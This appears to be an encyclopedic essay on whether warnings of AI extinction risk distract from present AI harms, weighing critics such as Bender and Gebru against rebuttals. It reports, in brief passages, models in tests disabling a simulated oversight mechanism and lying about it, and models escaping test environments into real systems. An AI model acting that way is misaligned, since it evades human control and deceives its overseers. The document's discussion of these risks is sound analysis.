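# Whether Talk of Existential Risk from AI Distracts from Present Harms

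## The dispute and the terms it uses

The dispute over existential risk and present harms from AI is about what researchers, journalists and governments should pay attention to, and whether one concern crowds out the other. *Existential risk* is the risk that AI causes human extinction or an equally permanent disaster for humanity. *Present harms* are the damage that AI systems already do, such as biased or unaccountable decisions, exploitation of data workers, surveillance and fraud. Since 2023, many people who study present harms have argued that attention to existential risk reduces attention to those harms or action on them, a claim known as the *distraction hypothesis*. Others reply that the two concerns coexist, or that each strengthens the case for the other.

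### A benefits system and a model out of control

A well-documented present harm comes from the Netherlands. In 2013 the Dutch tax authorities introduced software that scored applications for childcare benefit by how likely they were to be incorrect or fraudulent. According to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021), the software used nationality as a risk factor, so non-Dutch applicants got higher scores. It also adjusted itself with experience, which reproduced the bias. A civil servant had to review each flagged case but got no information about why its score was high. The authorities suspended benefits and falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and caregivers, mostly from low-income families, of fraud. Some families lost their homes. The scandal brought down the Dutch government in January 2021. Deleting the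 nationality field would not have guaranteed a fair result, because a seemingly neutral feature such as a postal code can stand in for nationality. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) calls such a feature a proxy.

The Dutch software was an *automated decision system*, meaning software that makes or shapes decisions about people, for example in hiring, credit, housing or benefits. When software shapes a decision, a person often still signs it, which makes it hard to tell who is responsible. The same problem arises in an American lawsuit against Workday, whose software helps employers screen job applicants. The plaintiffs allege, but have not proven, discrimination by race, sex, age and disability, and more than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the company asked the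 judge to break up that group and described itself as "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge".

The usual example of existential risk from AI is loss of control over an advanced model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term for scenarios in which general-purpose AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Three conditions would have to be met at once. The system would have to be able to undermine human control, for example by hiding its behavior from monitors, carrying out long plans and copying itself to other machines. It would have to be inclined to do so, either because someone instructed it to or because training gave it goals its developers did not intend. And people would have to deploy it where it could do damage, for instance with access to a power grid or cloud computing.

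The Report, published in February 2026, drew its evidence of such behavior mainly from laboratories. In one set of tests, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. That summer OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers, disclosed within roughly a week of each other that models of theirs had escaped from test environments and entered real computer systems without permission, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Both companies paused some evaluations while they added monitoring. These incidents fall far short of extinction, and experts disagree about whether such behavior could lead to it. Some find extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never acquire the necessary capabilities or that monitoring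 will catch dangerous behavior in time.

The labels "near-term" for present harms and "long-term" for existential risk are common but misleading. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) points out that bias and inequality will be around for the foreseeable future, while failures of control may do significant harm within a decade, if they have not already. The breakouts of 2026 support the second point, because unauthorized access to somebody's computers is a harm that has already happened. Existential risk differs from present harms in the size and permanence of the disaster, whatever its date.

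The dispute also involves two overlapping research communities, *AI ethics* and *AI safety*. The first centers on present harms, and the second on catastrophic failure or misuse of advanced AI. Bristow and colleagues challenge the stereotype that ethics researchers see social problems and dismiss the hype, while safety researchers see a technical problem and believe the hype. They note that, in practice, both communities doubt that technology companies will take responsibility seriously, and both support many of the same policy proposals.

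### From the pause letter to Jacob Coxon

Two public letters made the dispute public in 2023. In the first, published on March 22, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with threats to human existence, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter received 31,810 signatures. The Decoder listed Elon Musk, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, among the signers.

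The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) covers more than its reputation suggests. It raises propaganda and lost jobs before "loss of control of our civilization", and its demands include liability for harm that AI causes. Its first footnote cites a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors. Bender and Gebru are now among the best-known critics of extinction talk. The letter's opponents still objected that it dwelt on speculative risks and disregarded harms the industry was already causing.

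On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published the second letter, a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it, as did Bengio, his fellow Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton, and academics in fields ranging from philosophy to climate science. The preamble to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* explains that the statement was kept short because people found the most severe risks hard to voice, and a succinct statement might open up discussion. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) adds that it is "crucial" to address the negative impacts of AI already felt across the world, which the signed statement does not mention.

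Unlike the first letter, which asked laboratories to stop something, the second asked nothing specific of anyone, and the heads of three leading laboratories signed it. Bender responded the same day in a tweet that Goudarzi (2023) quoted in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. She compared the signers to people who shout about a monster "to distract everyone from their practices", which she said included data theft, energy use and the scaling up of bias.

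The dispute revived on September 8, 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent about three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving the industry. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". The Associated Press reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Evan Hubinger, who leads work on alignment at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. Alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Hubinger's personal estimate that AI has a greater than 10 percent chance of killing everyone within a decade.

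Within a week Altman, Amodei and Musk had joined the calls for a slowdown, and critics were again calling talk of existential risk a distraction from present harms. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, called existential risk a highly convenient subject for executives who would rather not address known harms. In October Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, complained that the industry had been able to set the terms of debate. Gebru told the news program Democracy Now!, in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), that the extinction claims were overblown and that the real story was *regulatory capture*, in which rules or regulators come to serve the industry they should control. Coxon denied that his warning was a marketing stunt.

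Marcus fits neither side of this dispute. He had signed the pause letter, but two days after Coxon's announcement he argued in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) that AI already does harm and that constant talk of the end of the world has made matters worse. He also credited Coxon with showing the public what people inside the companies think.

### Diversion and misallocation

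The distraction hypothesis contains two claims. Much of the argument about it goes wrong because some people defend one claim while others attack the other. *Diversion* is the causal claim that present harms get less attention than they would have without the talk of existential risk. *Misallocation* is the evaluative claim that the diverted attention would have been worth more if it had stayed on present harms.

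A labor ministry official might have ten hours a week for AI and spend all of them on hiring software. After a wave of extinction warnings, she moves six of those hours to advanced models, leaving four for hiring software. If the warnings caused the change, six hours a week have been diverted from present harms. An observer who shares Hubinger's estimate could agree that this is diversion but welcome it, and so deny that it is misallocation.

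Suppose instead that the ministry uses new money to hire a second official for advanced models, and the first keeps her ten hours. Another observer may believe that an hour spent on hiring software does more good than an hour spent on extinction, and may still have to admit that the warnings took nothing away from the work on hiring software. This observer would call it misallocation only if the hours had moved, because the loss would then have exceeded the gain. If hiring software still gets too little attention in that ministry, the cause is something else, perhaps employers' lobbying or a tight budget.

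Bristow and colleagues separate the same questions when they list what the two communities dispute. They distinguish how to allocate resources from how far resources are zero-sum, so that a gain for one cause is a loss for the other. They trace both disputes to a disagreement about how likely uncontrollable AI is. That may be why people who think extinction is far-fetched also tend to believe that talk of it has pushed their own concerns aside, though neither belief follows from the other.

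Whether an official's hours are misallocated depends on what she can accomplish in them, as well as on the probability of extinction. Six hours spent on a one-in-ten risk of extinction are wasted if nothing she can do in that time changes the odds, and so are six hours spent on hiring software if her ministry has no power over employers.

### Where diversion could occur

Attention can shift in at least three places. *Public concern* is how much ordinary people worry about biased or unaccountable systems. *Officials' agendas* are the hearings, speeches, summits and staff time that legislators, ministers and regulators give to a subject. *Adopted rules* are the provisions that governments put into force. A change in one does not necessarily lead to a change in the next.

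In September 2026, dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action in the days after Coxon's posts, Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*. Proposals ranged from a compulsory "kill switch" to a ban on superintelligence. But Republican leaders gave no sign of treating the matter as pressing, and the House had four working days left before the election. The one measure the speaker planned to bring to a vote dealt narrowly with data centers. The warnings had clearly reached many members' agendas but had not produced a rule. Counting statements about extinction cannot show whether the warnings pushed anything else off those agendas.

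Determining whether extinction warnings divert attention from present harms requires a comparison with what would have happened without them. A rising or falling trend alone cannot show this. In one invented example, a legislature holds 10 hearings on biased systems one year and 14 the next, after a burst of extinction warnings. If it would have held 20 without the warnings, they reduced the number of hearings by 6, even though the increase looks like coexistence. In another invented example, hearings fall from 10 to 6 because a new majority dislikes regulation. If they would have fallen to 4 without the warnings, the warnings softened the decline.

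Researchers can create the missing comparison for public concern with survey experiments. They show an extinction warning to one randomly chosen group but not to another, then ask both how much they worry about present harms. No one can do this with a government, so the substitutes for studying agendas and rules are weaker: plans that officials made before the warnings, successive drafts of a law, similar jurisdictions where the warnings had less reach, and testimony about why a proposal died. Each can mislead. For example, an early draft records what its drafters wanted, but that version may never have had enough votes to pass.

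### Comparing what a policy contains

A policy can also discuss a risk at length and do nothing about it, so it helps to have terms for the rules and pledges themselves. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Laws often identify such models by the amount of computation used to train them. A *frontier-safety measure* is a rule or pledge aimed at catastrophic risks from frontier models, for example through testing, reporting or audits. A *present-harm provision* is a rule or pledge aimed at harms AI already causes, such as a duty to test a hiring tool for discrimination.

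To compare provisions within one policy, it helps to ask the same five things of each:

- Legal force: does it impose a duty, or only recommend or promise something?
- Whom it binds: companies, employers, government agencies, or nobody in particular?
- Deadline: by when must they act?
- Enforcement: who checks, and what can they do to someone who fails to comply?
- Money: does the policy pay for the work?

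Suppose an invented country adopts a 40-page order on AI. Discrimination in hiring and benefits takes up 25 pages, catastrophic risk the other 15. Stripped to the five points, the order looks like this:

| | Hiring and benefits software | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | "Encourages" tests for discrimination | Requires safety tests and a report of the results |
| Whom it binds | Nobody | Every developer above a computation threshold |
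| Deadline | None | 90 days |
| Enforcement | None | A new office with the power to fine |
| Money | None | 20 million a year |

The order's only binding requirements concern frontier models, although it devotes more pages to present harms. Conversely, a law may open with a statement about the survival of humanity but impose duties only on employers.

The table still does not establish diversion. An earlier draft of the order may have required employers to test their software. It would be diversion if the ministry dropped that duty after the extinction warnings so that its few specialists could staff the new office, but not if it dropped the duty a year before the warnings, when employers objected. The finished order would read the same in both cases.

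Older laws further complicate the comparison. The age claim against Workday rests on the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, a general employment law. In the Dutch case, the data protection authority fined the tax administration 2.75 million euros under the EU's general privacy law, as IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros* reports. A government that adds no new provision on present harms may therefore still have enforceable rules against some of these harms, and a comparison limited to its newest AI policy would miss them.

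## The case that extinction warnings draw officials away from present harms

The critique took shape within days of the pause letter of March 2023, which cited the 2021 paper *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* in its first footnote. Bender, Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the paper, put out a statement objecting to the letter. According to the essay *Don’t Believe the (Criti)-hype*, they held that the risks had never been about AI "becoming too powerful" but, as they had argued for years, about the concentration of power in a few hands, the reproduction of oppression and the waste of energy. Bender repeated the point on public radio, in Marketplace's *Do we have an AI hype problem?* (2023), saying that people should worry more about the harm the technology was already causing.

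### The critics' position

Much of the early criticism was about evidence. After Geoffrey Hinton began warning publicly about AI, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, complained of science fiction "dressed up as science". They wrote that experts had been warning of real and present risks for years. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, said that there was "no more evidence now than there was in 1950" for existential risk from AI. She added that "ghost stories are contagious" in an *MIT Technology Review* article that The Living Library excerpted in June 2023. Deborah Raji, who studies how to audit algorithms, objected that the science-fiction story distracted people from problems they could start working on immediately.

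Whittaker's comparison with 1950 is less convincing now. The laboratory tests and the breakouts of 2026 do not make extinction likely, but they give officials evidence to examine. Raji's objection depends less on the state of the evidence. Officials may be able to do little this year about a danger even if it is real, while an auditor can examine a hiring tool tomorrow.

In June 2023, the journal *Nature* sided with the critics in an editorial that told readers to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. Price and Connelly (2023) replied in *Nature and the Machines* that the journal had ignored the consequences of being wrong. Their reply addresses whether attention to extinction risk is misallocated, but not whether extinction warnings draw officials away from present harms.

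Joy Buolamwini, the computer scientist who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, told Strickland in *5 Questions for Joy Buolamwini* that the "x-risk" that concerned her was the risk of being "excoded", her word for being harmed by AI systems. She said such systems can kill people slowly by cutting off health care, housing and economic opportunity. *We need to focus on the AI harms that already exist* (Buolamwini, 2023), an extract from her book *Unmasking AI*, gives examples of more sudden harm, such as software that wrongly flags someone as a criminal suspect and self-driving cars that fail to track pedestrians. She objected that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones draws money and legislators' attention away from the existing ones. Her examples also undercut the common assumption that one side of the dispute cares about lives and the other about fairness.

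In August 2023, Bender and Alex Hanna, research director of the Distributed AI Research Institute, published *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* in Scientific American. They wrote that corporate laboratories produce reports that "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". The present harms they list include wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft by management software, and the traumatic, badly paid work of labeling toxic text. They dismissed the voluntary commitments that AI companies had made to President Biden that summer as toothless.

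Two months later, Bender told two House subcommittees that they should instead require that people be told when automation has played a part in a decision about them (*Written Testimony of Emily M. Bender*, 2023). She also said that developers should document their training data and how well their systems perform, that some person or organization should answer for every output, and that people whom a system harms should have recourse.

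*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), published in September 2025 by the research and advocacy organization AlgorithmWatch, is a more guarded version of the critique. Loi and colleagues take long-term risks seriously and accept that work on accountability and work on long-term safety could inform each other. They object to how longtermism sets priorities. They define longtermism as the idea that effects on the far future should dominate decisions, and its adherents combine it with expected value, the size of an outcome multiplied by its probability. Suppose a program lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million, and a trillion people will live in the future if humanity survives. The program is then worth a million lives, so it outranks one that restores benefits to 30,000 families, or even to 300,000. Rights and dignity do not fit into such a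 sum, so the method leaves them out while appearing neutral. Loi and colleagues conclude that the two perspectives clash because "one framework is designed to override the other".

The case for putting extinction risk ahead of present harms depends less on longtermism than Loi and colleagues suggest. Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10 percent chance of extinction implies over 800 million expected deaths among people now alive, without counting future generations. Giving up longtermism would not change the priorities of someone who accepts that estimate. Loi and colleagues also object that such percentages are personal judgments about something without precedent, and that calculating with them creates false precision. That objection is a reason to treat the estimate as uncertain, but not to assume the risk is small.

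All of these critics claim that extinction warnings draw officials' attention away from present harms, but few explain how. Six explanations recur in their writing. Each leads to different predictions, so evidence against one does not refute the others.

### Limited attention

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues (*Noema*, July 2023), gives the most explicit causal account. Governments pass only so many laws a year, and academics can study only so many risks. People also take cues from one another about what deserves attention, so institutions tend to settle on the same few subjects. Extinction is dramatic enough to become one of them. Regulators then write rules with superintelligence in mind (AI that is better than people at almost any mental task) and spend less time on other harms. BMJ's *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024) adds that bias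 and privacy hazards start to look trivial beside annihilation. If so, officials may neglect them even when they have time to address them.

Rules meant to reduce extinction risk can also worsen present harms, even if officials remain as attentive to those harms as before. For example, a government might restrict the open release of models and training data to keep dangerous systems from spreading. Richards and colleagues warn that this could hamper efforts to make AI transparent and to prevent monopolies.

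They also argue that putting existential risk first may impair work on known risks, but that the reverse is not true. Their reason is that a rogue AI would have to pass several checkpoints before it could kill everyone. It would need a fully automated economy to do without people, or control of weapons, or the ability to manipulate people into acting for it, and officials have reason to watch all of these anyway. The argument is weaker if the dangerous stage is hard to see, since a model that hides its behavior from monitors could pass a checkpoint unnoticed. Some present harms are also unrelated to these checkpoints, so work on them, such as auditing a hiring tool, does nothing to stop a model from breaking into a computer.

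The clearest confirmation within a government would be an office that canceled scheduled inspections of hiring software to staff a frontier AI unit, with a memo giving that reason. If other offices did the same within months, that would support the claim about copying. The account would be weaker if frontier work came with its own money and staff, or if it took time from an unrelated subject, such as cryptocurrency. Officials have limited attention, so some subject must get less of it, but that subject need not be algorithmic bias.

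### Blame that moves to the machine

Bender told the House subcommittees that talk of malevolent thinking machines is "a deflection and a distraction". In her view, it distracts by drawing attention to imaginary scenarios, and it deflects by leading people to see the danger in the technology rather than in the choices of those who build and use it. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) had raised a similar objection to the extinction statement in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, published the day the statement appeared. They argued that the phrase "risk from AI" suggests a rogue agent and hides the negligent or malicious people who control the technology.

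In a typical extinction warning, the AI is the subject of the sentence, and it escapes, deceives and kills. Listeners therefore look for the cause inside the machine and favor better control of machines as the remedy. They come to see the company that built the system and released it for profit as a bystander, or even as the rescuer, and they stop discussing its liability.

Survey researchers could test whether wording affects whom people blame by describing the same accident to two groups, to one as the act of an AI system and to the other as the act of a company, and asking who should pay. To test whether the wording also affects the law, researchers could search court filings and bills for companies that cite their models' autonomy as a defense, and for officials who accept that defense.

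Some of the record counts against the account. The pause letter asked for liability for harm caused by AI. When Workday was sued over hiring decisions, it denied making them and did not blame a rogue machine. Companies had ways to disclaim responsibility long before 2023, so a disclaimer supports the account only if it draws on the extinction warnings.

### Danger as advertising

A warning that a product could end the world is also a claim that the product is extraordinarily powerful. Bender and Hanna argue in *The AI Con*, excerpted in Literary Hub's *On the Very Real Dangers of the Artificial Intelligence Hype Machine*, that false comparisons between brains and computers inspire awe, which attracts investors who are afraid of missing out. Their money then buys market share and political influence, which make the companies harder to regulate. Customers who believe the claims also check the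 output less. Bender made the argument again in 2026, telling the BBC that the companies' alarms belonged to a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

The book's example of investment is Microsoft's plan to put $10 billion into OpenAI, which was announced in January 2023, two months before the pause letter. It is therefore evidence for the broad claim that awe at machine minds attracts money, rather than the narrower claim that extinction warnings do.

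An incident from the spring of 2026 is weak evidence for a similar reason. Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) recounts how an analyst at a US special operations command used a chatbot to prepare a report on a Chinese ship's cargo. The chatbot invented components for a nuclear weapons program, and military planes had taken off to support a boarding before officials discovered the mistake. CNN, which reported the incident, attributed it to younger analysts' trust in AI and the Pentagon's aggressive adoption of the technology. Misplaced trust was plainly to blame, but ordinary advertising could have produced that trust without any mention of extinction.

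A researcher could isolate the effect of the warnings by comparing how investors respond to a warning with how they respond to an announcement of better performance. The view that warnings serve as advertising gains support if investment rises after warnings when the models have not changed, or if sales documents present the danger as a selling point. It loses support if customers cancel contracts and people demand bans after warnings. Bender's word "unsubstantiated" has become harder to defend since the breakouts of 2026, but true warnings can also serve as advertising.

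### Who counts as an expert

*Nature*'s editorial objected that doomsday talk lets a "homogeneous group" of executives and technologists dominate the conversation about risk and regulation. Amba Kak, director of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social consequences of AI, told the journal that letters from industry leaders were "essentially drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert". Civil-society groups made a similar complaint to the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, that autumn.

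According to this argument, how officials define the problem determines whom they consult. If the danger is that an advanced model escapes control, the people who know most about it are those who build such models, and only they can examine the largest ones closely, so officials consult them. Officials don't consult benefits claimants, who could tell them a good deal about benefits software but little about the inside of a model. The developers then give advice about the problems they study. Hanna and Bender add in Scientific American that officials often cannot check this advice because corporate laboratories keep their data secret.

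Donors outside the companies have also shaped who gets heard. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that over the past decade wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars urging elite institutions to take existential risk from AI seriously, and that this spending created a pipeline of people into laboratories, think tanks and the federal government. Loi and colleagues follow one of these people, Max Katz, whom an Open Philanthropy fellowship placed with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Open Philanthropy is a foundation with roots in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good through evidence and calculation. Heinrich later became one of four senators who led the Senate's forums on AI policy. Loi and colleagues call this a direct channel of influence. The placement certainly shows access, but to establish influence they would need some idea of what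 Heinrich would have done without Katz, since a senator who already cared about AI is the most likely to take on such a fellow.

Witness lists offer a better test. The account would look strong if laboratory staff and safety researchers took a larger share of the seats at hearings after the spring of 2023 and officials then adopted their definition of the problem, and weak if the lists merely grew longer. Bender's appearance before the House, less than five months after the extinction statement, shows that critics were not shut out, although one hearing cannot show how much access they had.

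The donors' network and the developers also have different aims, and many in the network would like the developers to stop. Some advocates have lately taken their case to the public. One such group, ControlAI, has paid YouTube creators to collaborate on videos. The Philadelphia Inquirer found that one of these collaborations drew 1.6 million views, while all the videos on ControlAI's own channel drew just over 8,000 in 2025 and 2026. ControlAI's founder said that the public knew too little about the issue. The movement would have less reason to pay for such videos if officials were already doing what it wanted.

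### New rules that delay old laws

In an interview with *The Atlantic*, excerpted by the AI Now Institute, Kak said that talk of futuristic risks distracts from what really scares the companies, which is "regulation today." A call for special rules for frontier models implies that existing law does not cover them. Legislators then start designing a new agency, which can take years, while the authorities that enforce employment, consumer and competition law wait for the outcome. The new law may also replace stronger existing ones.

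In September 2026, the lawyer Zephyr Teachout saw extinction warnings drawing officials away from present harms. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), she noted that AI companies were warning about their own products while asking for immunity from laws against collusion, a regulator for AI alone, and federal law that would displace state law (preemption). Each request would release the companies from a law that already binds them.

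In 2023, critics were suspicious of Altman's suggestion that the US government license companies it trusted to train AI models. Emad Mostaque, who ran the smaller developer Stability AI, called licenses "a kinda moat", and The Conversation argued that they would help Google, OpenAI and Microsoft keep out competitors. Gebru made a different charge in October 2026, telling Democracy Now! that the industry's leaders were lobbying for "self-policing and self-regulation" so that nobody could hold them liable under existing laws.

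A company trying to minimize its costs might well favor licenses one year and voluntary pledges another. But if both count as regulatory capture, and so does open opposition to rules, the theory can be tested only if some other behavior would count against it. Such evidence could include a company's support for a rule that costs it more than it costs its rivals, or that leaves it exposed to lawsuits under older laws.

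Some critics of the industry want new rules too. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) blame Congress for never having regulated the markets in data, cloud computing and search on which AI depends. They argue that a government that relies on laws written for other industries builds up "regulatory debt", much as programmers who take shortcuts to meet a deadline make every later change harder. They want Congress to reduce this debt by setting up an expert agency. If they are right, existing law alone is not enough, and a proposal for a new agency is not in itself a sign of stalling.

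If extinction warnings delay action on present harms, there should be evidence of it, such as an investigation that an agency shelved until frontier rules were ready, or a clause in a new statute that removes an older duty. The argument would fail wherever enforcement continued at its earlier pace. The plaintiffs in the Workday case have pursued their age discrimination claim under a 1967 statute while Congress debated superintelligence.

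### A race between nations

*Nature*'s editorial also argued that the image of AI as an all-powerful machine feeds competition between countries, which encourages investment and weakens the case for regulation. If AI gives decisive power to whichever country has it first, any rule that slows domestic companies helps a rival. A government that accepts this has a reason to drop bias audits as well as safety tests. The race would therefore still draw officials away from present harms, even though it would also draw them away from existential risk.

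On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed voluntary safety standards at the White House. "We have a very big lead, and we're going to keep our lead," Trump said in remarks included in the broadcast *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026). He then compared AI with the Industrial Revolution. None of these remarks concerned extinction, and the prospect of wealth is enough to start a race without extinction warnings.

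The evidence for this claim would be stronger if an official cited AI's power to overwhelm a country as the reason for dropping a rule on hiring software or police surveillance. If governments heard the same warnings and agreed to slow down together, that would be evidence against it. People who give such warnings asked for a slowdown in 2023 and again in 2026. They describe AI as both powerful and dangerous, and the critics assume that governments will respond to the power rather than the danger.

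### Intent and effect

The critics use similar language but disagree about motive. Hanna and Bender call the companies' warnings "posturing" and a "maneuver". Richards and colleagues think that most people who raise the alarm are sincere and have not considered the consequences of doing so in public. Evidence for one of these positions may not support the other. Internal messages could prove that a company set out to distract officials without showing that any official was distracted. If warnings did lead a ministry to abandon its work on benefits software, the damage would be the same whether or not the people who gave them were sincere.

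The public evidence that developers intend to distract officials is mostly about incentives and timing. The magazine Undark argued after the extinction statement that discussing a hypothetical threat costs a developer less than repairing a present harm. Tech Policy Press pointed out that Altman signed the statement soon after suggesting that OpenAI might have to leave Europe over proposed EU rules on present concerns such as copyright, privacy and policing. But an executive who feared extinction and disliked those rules for commercial reasons would have done the same. Incentives can also draw attention away from present harms without any plan, if sincere executives find extinction easier to talk about.

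The industry was also divided over extinction warnings. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who co-wrote the *Noema* essay, is a vice president at Google, and some company leaders called extinction talk a distraction.

Gebru and Marcus both think extinction warnings have served the AI companies, but they blame different people. Gebru told Duran (2026), in *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)*, that the warnings carry a "coded message" that there will be utopia if "the good guys" control the machine and an apocalypse if anyone else does. She connected the latest round of warnings to defense contracts and to the share offerings that OpenAI and Anthropic were planning. In the same answer, she said the companies were now using the danger as an excuse not to go public, which conflicts with the connection she drew to the offerings. Anthropic went public two weeks later, in what the Associated Press called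 the biggest offering ever.

Gebru does not describe the executives as simple frauds. She recalled asking Musk in 2015 why AI worried him more than climate change, and he answered that only AI could kill every human. She also said that such men want to save the world. Her anecdote fits poorly with the idea that the warnings are a sales pitch, since Musk was saying this seven years before ChatGPT.

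Marcus accepts that people at these companies believe what they say, and he treats Hubinger's reply to Coxon as corroboration. The post that Hubinger was answering also said that many executives tone down their fears for the press, which would be odd if the fears were advertising. Marcus blames the "Doomers", campaigners who he estimates have raised close to a billion dollars and who he says have no idea how to bring about change. Whenever they announce that AI will kill everyone, he says, venture capitalists "toss in billions more". He thinks a decade of this has, on net, made the frontier companies richer and more powerful, and he considers that concentration of power highly dangerous in itself.

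Gebru and Marcus also disagree about the technology. Gebru says that "magical machine gods don't exist", while Marcus expects superintelligence eventually but doubts that it is near or would kill everyone. They are closer on oversight. In October 2026, Marcus predicted that AI would cause deaths and called self-regulation and the White House's safety framework insufficient, according to Moriarty (2026), in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*.

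Private messages showing that the warnings were sincere would damage Gebru's account but not Marcus's. His depends on how much the companies would have raised if nobody had warned of extinction, and he offers no estimate of that. Investors had other reasons to fund them, above all the rapid improvement of the models. Marcus's account also doesn't require officials to lose interest in present harms. If he is right, the warnings made those harms worse by enriching the companies responsible for them, which could happen even while legislatures held more hearings on bias than ever.

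## The case that the two concerns do not compete

Most critics have made their case in editorials, interviews and opinion pieces, which leave many steps of the argument unstated. In January 2025 seven researchers, most of them philosophers, wrote out those steps to test them in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025). They concluded that the charge of distraction "lacks empirical support". Other people have replied that present harms and existential risk share causes, or that an existential disaster would be so large that it deserves attention even if it is unlikely. Some of these replies deny that attention is diverted, while others would at most show that any diverted attention was well spent, which answers only the charge of misallocation.

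### The argument in two premises

Swoboda and colleagues drew on *Nature*'s editorial, a blog post by the philosopher David Thorstad, and reported remarks by Gebru and by Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch. They wanted a plausible line of reasoning, and they disclaim any attempt to represent exactly what each critic believes. Their version of the argument runs as follows:

- Effects premise: talk of existential risk increases hype and investment; it leads technology executives to dominate policy discussions while advocating self-regulation; it leads AI companies to frame public discussion around future risks; and it leads politicians to focus their legislative proposals on future AI.
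- Linking premise: if the talk has these effects, it distracts from the real harms that AI causes today.
- Conclusion: the talk distracts from those harms.

The argument is valid, so any fault must lie in a premise. Swoboda and colleagues test the effects premise by asking whether each effect exists and whether talk of existential risk caused it. They test the linking premise by asking whether the effect would distract anyone from present harms.

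| Alleged effect | Does it exist? | Did the talk cause it? | Would it distract? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Yes: funding for generative AI nearly octupled in a year, to $25.2 billion | No evidence; ChatGPT is a simpler explanation | Not shown; more investment could also support work on present problems |
| Executives dominate policy discussions | They are prominent, but so are others | Their existing power and resources explain it better | It could, but companies in many markets push for self-regulation |
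| Companies frame discussion around future risks | Limited evidence | Companies seem to use other strategies | Somewhat, if the framing is abstract and plays down present harms |
| Politicians focus bills on future AI | Recent laws suggest otherwise | The evidence contradicts it | In principle |

### How well the answers hold up

The answer about investment is the most convincing. Swoboda and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT attracted the money, and that the rush of investment then made people worry more about extinction. The timing fits, since ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and Microsoft's $10 billion plan for OpenAI both came before the pause letter. It does not rule out a smaller contribution from the warnings, such as Marcus alleges, and Swoboda and colleagues did not try to measure one.

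Swoboda and colleagues argue that executives do not dominate, since academics, politicians, philanthropists and members of civil society signed the extinction statement alongside the heads of laboratories. But signing the statement does not show that someone had access to ministers. Their comparison with tobacco and energy executives is better. Those executives had great influence over policy while minimizing the risks of their products, so executives evidently do not need frightening forecasts to influence policy. A critic could still ask whether the forecasts made AI executives more influential than they would otherwise have been.

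The evidence about framing is the thinnest, since it consists of one incident at each of two companies. In February 2024 Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told employees that biased and historically inaccurate images from the company's Gemini model were "unacceptable", and Google took the feature offline. Swoboda and colleagues infer from this that companies care about immediate harms to their brands. They probably do, but a message to staff after an embarrassment is weak evidence of what Google told legislators. In the other incident, whistleblowers alleged in a complaint to the US securities regulator that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to keep employees from alerting regulators to safety risks. Swoboda and colleagues infer that OpenAI's strategy was to restrict discussion of all harms, rather than to use extinction as a distraction. But a company could silence its employees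 while its chief executive talks about extinction to distract from other harms.

They add that frightening officials would be a risky way to distract them, because frightened officials may regulate more. The reaction in Congress to Coxon's posts in September 2026 somewhat supports this. But the argument only counts against the claim that the distraction is deliberate.

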